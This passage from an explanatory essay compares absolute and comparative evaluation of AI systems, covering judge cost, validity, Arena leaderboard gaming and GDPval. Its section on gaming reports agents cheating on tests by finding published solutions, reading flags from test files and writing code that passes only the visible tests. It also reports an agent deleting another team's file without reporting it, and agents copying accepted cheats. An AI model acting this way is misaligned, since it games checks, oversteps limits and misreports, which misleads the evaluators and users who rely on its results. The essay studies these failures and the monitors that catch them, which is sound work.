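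The treatment of ties explains some of the rest. About half of the experts' preferences in the counterspeech experiment were ties, so a judge that rarely declares a tie would disagree with the experts on about half of the pairs. In the formatting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, a tie was always the correct answer. A ranking of systems can still be accurate when a judge chooses arbitrarily between equal answers, if those choices favor each system equally often.

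The studies also used different judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* used two small OpenAI models, while Tripathi and colleagues and Alali and colleagues used open models that are now old. The choice of judges can matter a lot. In Anand's results, leaving out three of the nine judges raised the ceiling for MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.798. Newer judges may be less swayed by a confident tone, but the experiments with distracting features didn't include current ones.

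On this evidence, the third step of the argument holds for telling systems apart when their answers differ mainly in quality, but fails when the answers are equally good or differ mainly in style. Side-by-side marking may be a compromise, because the judge can compare the answers and still give them equal marks.

### The cost of equal precision

The fourth step depends on time as well as error. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, comparing took 27 to 73 percent as long as scoring. But those times are for a whole questionnaire, and people who compare may give fewer judgments. If the ten photographs formed five pairs, people spent about 7 seconds estimating each age and 6 seconds making each comparison. Reading takes longer than looking at a photograph, and a judge who compares two essays has to read both.

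In a 2019 analysis of earlier comparative judgement projects, Verhavert and colleagues estimated that each essay needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Each comparison counts for two essays, so with 12 comparisons per essay, a set of 564 essays would need 3,384 comparisons. Marking every essay twice would take 1,128 marks, so comparison would save time only if comparing two essays took less than a third as long as marking one.

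The price of a model judge depends mainly on how much text it processes. *The Coin Flip Judge?* recommends repeating comparisons, because it took a majority vote of 11 verdicts, on average, to match the judge's usual verdict 95 percent of the time. This makes sense when the verdict on one particular pair matters. For ranking systems by their marks, Anand found that repetition was never the best use of the money. With 120 marks per system on MT-Bench tasks, the best plan was to have four judges each mark 30 tasks once. With 1,080 marks, it was to have ten judges each mark 108 tasks once.

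With 12 systems and 24 tasks, one judge reads 288 answers to mark them all. Comparing each system with a baseline in both orders takes 576 comparisons, so the judge reads 1,152 answers. Comparing every system with every other in both orders takes 3,168 comparisons. An evaluator could therefore have about four judges mark every answer for the same amount of reading as the baseline comparisons. By Anand's formula, using four current judges would raise the ceilings for scoring, which range from 0.798 to 0.929 with one judge, to between 0.94 and 0.98. That is close to the 0.986 that a single judge reached by comparing.

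## How each kind of evaluation is gamed

Gaming an evaluation means raising its result without raising the quality it is meant to measure. If a developer notices that a model overspends on travel plans and trains it to keep to a budget, the model has improved, even if the developer only wanted a better score. If the developer instead trains it on the test's own plan for Lisbon, the score rises but the model still overspends on a plan for Porto. Gaming also differs from honest error, as with the ELT-Bench program that marked correct growth rates as wrong, which nobody was exploiting.

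By this definition, gaming doesn't have to be deliberate. A model may answer a test correctly only because the answers were on a web page in its training data. Either way, the evaluator can test whether the gain persists on new tasks of the same kind.

Huyen thinks comparative evaluation is relatively hard to game because it has no reference answers to train on. This rules out the most familiar way to game a fixed test, but comparative evaluation can still be gamed in other ways.

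### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a test's tasks or answers appear in a system's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a test's 500 tasks without having memorised any answers. If it has memorised the answers to 100 typical tasks, it gets all of those right and 60 percent of the rest, so its score rises to 68 percent.

A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for passages from the test. Outsiders rarely have that data, but they can give the model the start of a task and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word, or includes a detail found only in the official solution. They can also compare its scores on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. None of these checks is conclusive. A text search misses paraphrases, a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it, and newer tasks may simply be harder.

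An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination, meaning that the agent uses information the evaluator didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much this and other shortcuts can inflate a score. Twenty-two models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks in which they had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag. They passed 41.5 percent of the attempts but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating. Some models searched the web for published solutions, and some read the flag from the test's own files. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, 8 of them without cheating, and GPT-5.4 passed 10, only 2 of them without cheating.

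In an earlier audit, NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of the records from Cybench, a cybersecurity test. In Kouremetis's experiment, 78 of the 506 attempts, or 15 percent, were passes that involved cheating. The audits covered different runs, so the gap may reflect newer models, different settings or a more thorough search. NIST warned that its review tool could miss cases.

### Passing the check without doing the task

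Agents can also satisfy a grader without looking up any answers, a behaviour known as reward hacking. An agent asked to repair a function might write code that returns the expected result for each visible test and fails on all other inputs.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 percent, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, so models from the same company can differ greatly.

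Gray Swan's rates include other improper shortcuts besides tampering with a grader. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates therefore show how readily an agent takes improper shortcuts, and an evaluator can't subtract them from the agent's score on another test.

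Cheating can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 50 percent of a test without cheating. Model B solves 45 percent and passes a fifth of the rest by cheating, so it scores 56 percent and ranks above A.

How often agents cheat depends on their circumstances as well as on the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated if it had been accepted, and 34 percent still cheated if an AI reviewer had rejected it. An evaluator who lets agents read one another's work may therefore measure imitation along with the models' own tendencies.

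Telling agents not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions listed the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Under them, the share of attempts with any cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more under some of the instructions than without them.

Evaluators therefore have to examine what agents did as well as what they delivered. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a language model read the full record of each run and look for out-of-bounds actions. It tested this monitor on cheating that people had already found, and treats the monitor's estimates of how often agents cheat as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

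*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in its tasks so that a program, rather than a judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the measurement more reliable, but it can't reveal loopholes the evaluator doesn't know about.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers can game a public vote by training a model to suit the voters, though there are no grader's files to tamper with. In April 2025, Meta released the language model Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high position on Arena. The version on Arena was a different one, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, reports that this version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons.

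Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the model was customised for human preference. When Arena tested the ordinary version, it ranked only 32nd. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model experimental. But Meta hadn't said that the results didn't apply to the model people could download. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had used different models for different tests. The Decoder quotes him saying the results "were fudged a little bit".

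Voters preferred the experimental version's answers, so its score fairly measured what they liked, but it was misleading as a measure of the model Meta released. To get that score, Meta needed only a good idea of what voters enjoy, not an answer key.

### The best of several entries

Meta also had 27 private variants on Arena shortly before the Llama 4 release, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). A developer could publish one variant and withdraw the others without revealing their scores. The paper combined several sources covering 2 million Arena comparisons and 243 models. Its variant counts are approximate because Singh and colleagues identified the anonymous models' makers by asking the models themselves.

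Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose two variants both deserve a score of 1400, but chance makes each one's measured score 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A developer who tests only one gets 1400 on average. A developer who tests both and publishes the higher score gets 1410 unless both were unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is

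0.75 × 1410 + 0.25 × 1390 = 1405.

The extra five points come entirely from luck. The effect grows with the number of variants and shrinks with the number of votes. The table shows the estimated effect for equally good variants whose scores are normally distributed. An Arena score has a margin of error of about 20 points with 1,000 votes and about 10 points with 4,000.

| Variants tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 4,000 votes each |
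|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 8 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 11 points |

A 20-point gain means winning about 53 percent of matches instead of 50, which is a small difference in quality. But only 29 points separated first place from tenth in mid-November 2026, so a gain that size could move a model up several places.

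Singh and colleagues also tried this on Arena itself. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose that they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

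### Arena's reply

Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It estimated that private testing inflated scores by about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported much larger gains from simulations, giving about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

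Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Arena's figure, which is close to those in the table, counts only luck. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, its technical note on the simulation, Arena objects that Singh and colleagues also let the variants differ in true score, and argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair point when the best-scoring variant really is better, but a weaker one when the variant has only become better at pleasing voters, as the experimental Maverick seems to have done.

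Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margins of error. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from exactly this kind of chance variation. Arena's first response had stressed that it publishes scores only for models the developer releases. Willison similarly objected that this skipped over the problem of developers choosing which score to publish.

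Arena's rules have since gone further in places than the changes it promised. In 2025, it planned to mark a score as provisional, pending new votes, only if the developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the rule covered any model Arena had tested anonymously.

New votes correct well for luck, because the developer couldn't have chosen the variant based on votes that hadn't been cast. If 1,000 early votes inflated a score by 20 points and Arena combines them with new ones, the inflation falls to about 10 points after 1,000 new votes and about 2 points after 9,000.

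The table compares the recommendations by Singh and colleagues with Arena's later rules.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score, with no withdrawals | Developers may withdraw private variants, whose results stay private |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, only Arena's capacity |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
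| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Another rule responds to the problem with Maverick. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before the official release must confirm in writing that the version on Arena is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Arena also won't stop testing a public model once it has started, or withhold the model's score.

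### Training on what voters ask

Even though a vote has no answer key, a developer can prepare for it if it knows what people are likely to ask. Arena sends users' requests to the companies that run the models, so a developer gets more data when its model appears more often. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while the developers of 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7 percent in total. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 percent of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent.

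Arena said it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience. Weighting the votes keeps this unequal exposure from biasing the scores, but companies whose models are shown more often still get more data from users' requests.

Old requests are useful because users repeat them. In the conversations Cohere received, 7.3 percent of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To see how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o then judged each copy against Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's fixed set of requests.

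| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the knowledge test, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. Arena objected that Arena-Hard uses a model as the judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on Arena.

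The experiment also doesn't distinguish gaming from improvement. Practice on real requests may teach a model to answer such requests better, and a multiple-choice knowledge test wouldn't detect that. A fairer check would use new requests from people who don't visit Arena, with judges who look for errors as well as appealing answers. The result still weakens Huyen's argument, because developers can train for a comparison even when nobody has written down the right answers.

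### Rigged votes

People can also cast dishonest votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, using about 1.7 million past Arena votes on 129 models. They worked in a simulation to avoid corrupting the real ranking, and had warned Arena about the risk in September 2024.

Earlier research suggested that raising a model by one place would take more than 10,000 votes near the bottom of the ranking and more than 20,000 near the top. Min and colleagues found that a more efficient attack could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Rankings of closely matched models can be fragile even without an attacker, as shown by the reversal that came from removing two Arena votes. Arena has since collected many more votes, so the number needed today may be different.

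Arena filters out unusual voting patterns and votes by users who may know which model they are judging. It also checks for automated visitors and limits the daily votes from each internet address. Such a limit works well against an attack that needs 10,000 votes, but much less well against one that needs a few hundred. Min and colleagues tested several defences and concluded that Arena needs stronger ones.

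### The upkeep each style needs

The owner of a fixed test can keep its tasks secret, as Gray Swan does to keep them out of training data. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks for flaws, and outsiders found many of the problems with SWE-bench this way. Secrecy is also incomplete, because when a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer receives every task, though not the reference answers. The alternative is to keep paying experts to write new tasks.

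Tests of agents also need someone to check the runs. Kouremetis's study required auditing 1,518 records one by one. Software can do more of this work now, but people still have to check that it catches cheating. Because the records last, evaluators who discover a new way of cheating can search old runs and correct the scores.

Users supply a public vote with new tasks, but its operators have to verify who is voting and which model is answering. Arena can check that two models give similar answers, but it can't inspect a company's computers, so it relies partly on the developer's word that the models are the same. A dishonest vote may also be undetectable, because an honest user could have made the same choice.

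Much of this work is necessary only because a high public rank is valuable. A company that compares two models for its own use doesn't have to worry about hidden variants or rigged votes. But it still has to check for cheating if it scores agents with an automatic grader, because agents cheat even when nobody will publish the result.

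## What a score or a rank can be taken to mean

People can read too much into a result even when nobody has gamed it. Suppose a coding assistant solves 80 percent of a test's repair tasks, and a manager concludes that it could handle 80 percent of the company's own bug reports. That may be true, but only if the company's bugs resemble the test's and its programmers would accept the repairs that pass. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that a score alone measures, at best, performance on one dataset and one defined problem. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions.

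Validity depends on how well evidence supports those assumptions, so it is a property of a particular interpretation of a result, not of the test itself. The 80 percent result may be good evidence for buying an assistant whose repairs a programmer will review, but poor evidence for letting it change live software on its own.

### From an idea to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, describe four levels between an idea and a measurement. For a customer-support assistant, they might look like this:

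1. a broad idea, such as good customer support;
2. an explicit definition, such as that the customer doesn't need to write again within a week;
3. an instrument, made up of test tickets and a rule for marking the replies;
4. the numbers the instrument produces.

Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. People who dislike the result then can't tell whether they disagree about what good support is or about how well the test measures it. Customers and support staff can debate a written definition, but few of them can debate the code that marks the answers.

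*Validity*, the opening chapter of Truong and Koyejo's textbook, sorts the evidence for an interpretation into five kinds. The table applies them to the support assistant.

| Kind of evidence | What the evaluator checks |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the test tickets cover the problems customers really have |
| Relation to outcomes | Whether assistants with higher scores leave fewer customers writing in again |
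| Relation to other measures | Whether the ranking resembles that of other support tests more than that of, say, a spelling test |
| Other conditions | Whether the result holds in other languages, or after an update to the model |
| Consequences | Whether using the score does harm, for instance by encouraging developers to close tickets early |

The chapter also adopts the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's strict definition of validity: a test is valid for a quality only if the quality exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Nobody can confirm this from the scores alone. If models that do well on reasoning tests also do well on knowledge tests, they may have two abilities that developers tend to improve together, or one general ability that raises both scores. The two explanations can predict the same correlations, so the evaluator has to combine several kinds of evidence.

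### The evidence behind 445 tests

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model tests from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The table gives some of their main counts.

| What the test makers did | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
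| Marked at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Compared the test with others of similar qualities | 35.2% |
| Compared the models with people | 32.4% |
| Offered any evidence that the test measures what they intended | 53.4% |

Almost half of the tests therefore came with no evidence of validity. The 53.4 percent is a generous count, because it includes authors who merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Definitions didn't always settle what a test measured, since 47.8 percent of them concerned contested qualities such as harmlessness. The percentages are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also predates the more carefully built tests of 2026, such as FrontierCode.

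Bean and colleagues explain how reusing tasks from existing sources can narrow what a test measures without anyone noticing. School students can't use calculators on AIME, a mathematics exam, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles problems with large numbers.

### A bias test that tracks reasoning

An exam with only easy arithmetic covers too little of mathematics. A test can also pick up something that isn't part of the quality at all. The *Validity* chapter describes a model's result on each task as

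result = a × ability + b × nuisance + task-specific variation,

where the nuisance might be how well the model follows formatting rules, and a and b are how strongly each factor affects that task. Like the biases that voters share, a nuisance that affects many tasks doesn't average out as their number grows. Evaluators can often control a nuisance they know about, but a single test can't separate an unknown one from ability.

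Comparing many tests can help expose such a nuisance. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and grouped the tests by the quality their makers wanted to measure. If the labels are right, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do. After removing eight tests that were saturated or had formatting problems, they found that a reasoning test and a knowledge test agreed about as well as two tests from the same group. Tests of the same safety quality, such as refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly.

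In some cases, a test's format mattered more to the rankings than its subject. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests in three formats: multiple choice, free answers marked by exact match, and free answers marked by a language model. Sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

Scores on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can mislead. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their results on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. Developers often publish BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model, but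 a higher score may mean that the new model reasons better rather than that it is less biased.

Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise results on many tests at once. Safety may also consist of several unrelated things, so weak agreement between safety tests isn't necessarily a fault.

Two problems in absolute scoring come from the design of the tasks and the metric. Faulty or narrow tasks leave out part of the quality being evaluated, and a faulty metric adds something unrelated to it. In either case the score is still an exact number, but it measures something other than the intended quality.

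### Whose preference, and for what

A judge who picks the better answer without a marking rule decides alone what "better" means. In GDPval, an OpenAI test, professionals compare AI models' work with work by people in the same occupation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was especially good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. Someone who needs correct figures and will redo the layout might reasonably choose GPT-5 despite its lower rank.

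Claude's win rate varied with the type of file, from 14 percent for plain text to 46 percent for PDFs and 48 percent for PowerPoint presentations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). The judges may have been rewarding appearance, which matters less in plain text. But plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations, so the gap in win rates doesn't prove this.

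A ranking based on votes also depends on who votes, and software developers are heavily represented on Arena. Arena can measure precisely which answers its visitors prefer, but a hospital choosing a model to write letters to patients needs to know whether patients will understand them.

### 70 percent of tickets and 51 percent of comparisons

Even a well-defined preference for one model over another isn't enough to work out how well the preferred model performs. In an example from Huyen's *AI Engineering*, model A resolves 70 percent of a company's support tickets, and judges prefer model B to model A 51 percent of the time. We can't calculate from these figures how many tickets B would resolve.

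Suppose the judges are ideal for this purpose and always prefer a reply that resolves the ticket to one that doesn't, considering tone or clarity only when both replies succeed or both fail. Even then, all three cases in the table fit the facts.

| Out of 100 tickets | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models resolve it | 21 | 60 | 70 |
| Only A resolves it | 49 | 10 | 0 |
| Only B resolves it | 0 | 11 | 30 |
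| Neither resolves it | 30 | 19 | 0 |
| Judges prefer B | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| **B's resolution rate** | **21%** | **71%** | **100%** |

In case 1, B never resolves a ticket that A fails to resolve, but it has the better tone on every ticket that both resolve or both fail to resolve. In case 3, B resolves every ticket, but the judges prefer A's tone on 49 of the 70 that both resolve. B's resolution rate can therefore be anywhere from 21 to 100 percent. If the judges care more about tone than about whether the reply works, it can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

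More votes wouldn't narrow this range, because votes don't measure how many tickets B resolves. To find that out, the company has to do the work of absolute scoring, which means defining "resolved" and marking B's replies.

### Decisions that need a level

Truong and Koyejo name three decisions that depend on measurements of AI systems: whether to deploy one, which to prefer, and how to govern its use. Choosing between systems requires only a ranking, if at least one is acceptable. A company that has already decided to use one of two equally priced models can take the better one, and a developer can keep the better of two training runs.

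Deciding whether to deploy a system, or weighing its benefit against its cost, requires a level, meaning an estimate of how well the system does the job. Suppose B costs 20 cents more per ticket than A, and each unresolved ticket costs the company 5 dollars in staff time. B then pays for itself only if it resolves at least 4 more tickets per 100 than A, or 74 percent. In case 2 it resolves one more per 100, which saves 5 dollars but adds 20 dollars in cost.

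Even a large lead in preferences doesn't show that a new model is worth paying more for. In February 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would win more than 85 percent of comparisons with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, on professional tasks. The new model used 280 million tokens on the test, up from 58 million, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*. A customer whose work Sonnet 4.5 already did well enough might pay for the extra tokens and gain very little.

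Checking a model against a safety limit also requires measuring the model's own level. Suppose a developer will not release any model that gives useful help with a cyberattack in more than 1 in 1,000 attempts. If judges find the new model's replies safer than the old one's in 90 percent of comparisons, the developer still doesn't know whether the new model meets the limit, because the old model may have been far above it.

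An absolute score shows a system's level only on the test's own tasks. Barton, a researcher at the company Mercor, had 12 junior accountants attempt simplified tasks from an accounting test. Barton's *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (2026) reports an average score of about 37 percent for the accountants and 100 percent for Claude Opus 5. A month later, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a test of work in fields such as chip design and biology, on which the best model scores 12 percent. Neither the 100 percent nor the 12 percent is the level of current AI in general, so a company needs a score on tasks like its own.

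### Predicting results outside the test

People often cite Arena as a standard for checking other tests. Huyen notes that in 2023 AlpacaEval's developers found a correlation of 0.98 between its ranking and Arena's. AlpacaEval uses a fixed set of requests and a language model as judge, so a developer could use it to estimate an Arena rank without waiting for votes. But both rankings measure preference, and both could favour long answers. The *Validity* chapter similarly asks whether the preferences Arena collects are a valid standard of a model's quality.

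Preference rankings can also differ when the tasks differ. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon entered Arena's general ranking in first place. On GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of OpenAI's professional tasks, it ranked 14th, behind nine other models, some of them listed at several settings. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* gives it 1733 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, 1866. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about 68 percent of their comparisons. The two rankings may not include the same models, and each may be accurate for its own tasks. But Arena's general ranking would have been a poor guide for a buyer who wanted help with professional documents.

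Preferences on one site seem to predict preferences elsewhere better than they predict correctness. Arena found in its own fact-checking only a weak correlation between models' vote scores and their accuracy, and users of Computer Agent Arena ranked agents very differently than fixed tests with correct answers did.

There is less evidence about real work, and most of it comes from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Barton's study is useful because it gives people and models the same tasks. Claude Opus 5 got full marks in all 20 of its attempts and took less than 10 minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and 3 hours. Yet Barton points out that AI seems to have added little or nothing to productivity growth in US economic statistics, even though test scores have risen sharply.

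This may be partly because the tasks were well defined. Real work often begins with finding out what someone wants. Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42 percent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A score on complete instructions therefore overstates how well a model would do for a manager who gives vague ones. Barton's experiment covered only four tasks, so it can't show how much of an accountant's job a model could take over.

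According to a summary by Newsroom America, OpenAI's economists reported in December 2026 that business users' weekly requests to the company's most advanced models had risen 3.5-fold since April, and that use grew faster when benchmark results improved. This suggests that the benchmarks measure something customers value, although customers may also use a model more because they have read about its scores. Greater use also doesn't show that the work got better.

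### GDPval: comparison with a professional

Some evaluations combine absolute and comparative methods to give each preference a fixed reference point. GDPval does this by including a person's work in every comparison.

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each account for more than 5 percent of US economic output. In each sector, they selected the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the professional's finished work. People reviewed each task an average of five times.

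Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with the professional's, both unlabelled, and say which is better or whether they are equally good. They do this for a public subset of 220 tasks. The comparison isn't perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the original results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 percent by December 2025. Because every comparison includes a professional's work, these percentages show how often experts thought a model's work was at least as good as a professional's, which a rank among models would not show.

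This design removes the need to write a rubric for every task, but people still have to write the tasks. Judging also takes a lot of expert time, because each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did every task three times, and three experts judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons and about 2,000 hours per model. That is over 9 hours per task for each model, so after five models, judging a single task would have taken longer than writing a FrontierCode task. The total would be lower where one expert ranked several models' work together.

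Two experts agreed on 71 percent of comparisons. A judge model trained by OpenAI agreed with the experts on 66 percent. The model is far cheaper than using experts, but OpenAI still recommends expert judges and doesn't offer automatic results for all 220 tasks.

### When losing is good enough

GDPval also shows how easily someone can mistake an order for a level. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how much time a professional would save by letting GPT-5 try each task first. A professional needs 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, while GPT-5 needs about 4.5 minutes. The calculation assumes that the professional keeps the model's work if it beats the human version, which happened 39 percent of the time, and otherwise does the whole task again. The average time is then

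4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

Work can lose a comparison and still be usable. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29 percent bad or catastrophic. Most often they found the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23 percent of cases they thought GPT-5 should have won. If the professional redid only the bad and catastrophic work, about 18 percent of all tasks, the average time per task would fall to about 185 minutes, which is 2.2 times as fast as working without AI.

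The second estimate has weaknesses too. It assumes that every winning answer is usable, but an unusable answer can still beat poor human work. The experts rated about 3 percent of the losses catastrophic, which is nearly 2 percent of all tasks, and one such mistake could outweigh all the time saved if the reviewer missed it. Still, the same comparisons imply a saving of either 11 percent or 54 percent of the professional's time, depending on a question that can't be settled from the comparisons alone.

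### Other ways to join the two styles

Once models regularly beat the professional, an evaluator can compare them with a stronger model instead. GDPval-AA ranks models by comparing their work on OpenAI's tasks, and fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a score of 1600. The top three models are within 10 points of each other, with margins of error of about 26 points, so their order is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash implies that it would win about 82 percent of comparisons between the two. Unlike GDPval's percentages, this figure doesn't show how the model's work compares with a person's.

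A reference model can also make results hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led an earlier version of the ranking in June 2026, with 1890 points. The newer Opus 5.5 has 1866 points on the current version, but the lower score doesn't mean that models have got worse, because the two scores come from different versions.

Evaluators can also mark outputs side by side, which brought model judges closer to people's preferences in the language experiment by Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues. If the marks are clearly defined, such as "a client could use this without changes", the evaluator learns from one reading both how the outputs rank and how good each one is.

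| Design | Labour it saves | Labour it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a professional's work (GDPval) | Writing a rubric for each task | A finished piece of human work for each task, and expert comparisons for each model |
| Fixed tasks with a reference model (GDPval-AA) | Collecting new tasks and human work | New comparisons for each model, and a new scale when the version changes |
| Side-by-side marks | A separate round of marking to find the level | Defining the marks, and reading two answers each time |

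For evaluators who already pay experts to compare pieces of work, the cheapest improvement may be to also ask one question about each piece. A GDPval judge who has just spent over an hour comparing two documents could probably say within a minute whether each is good enough to send to a client.
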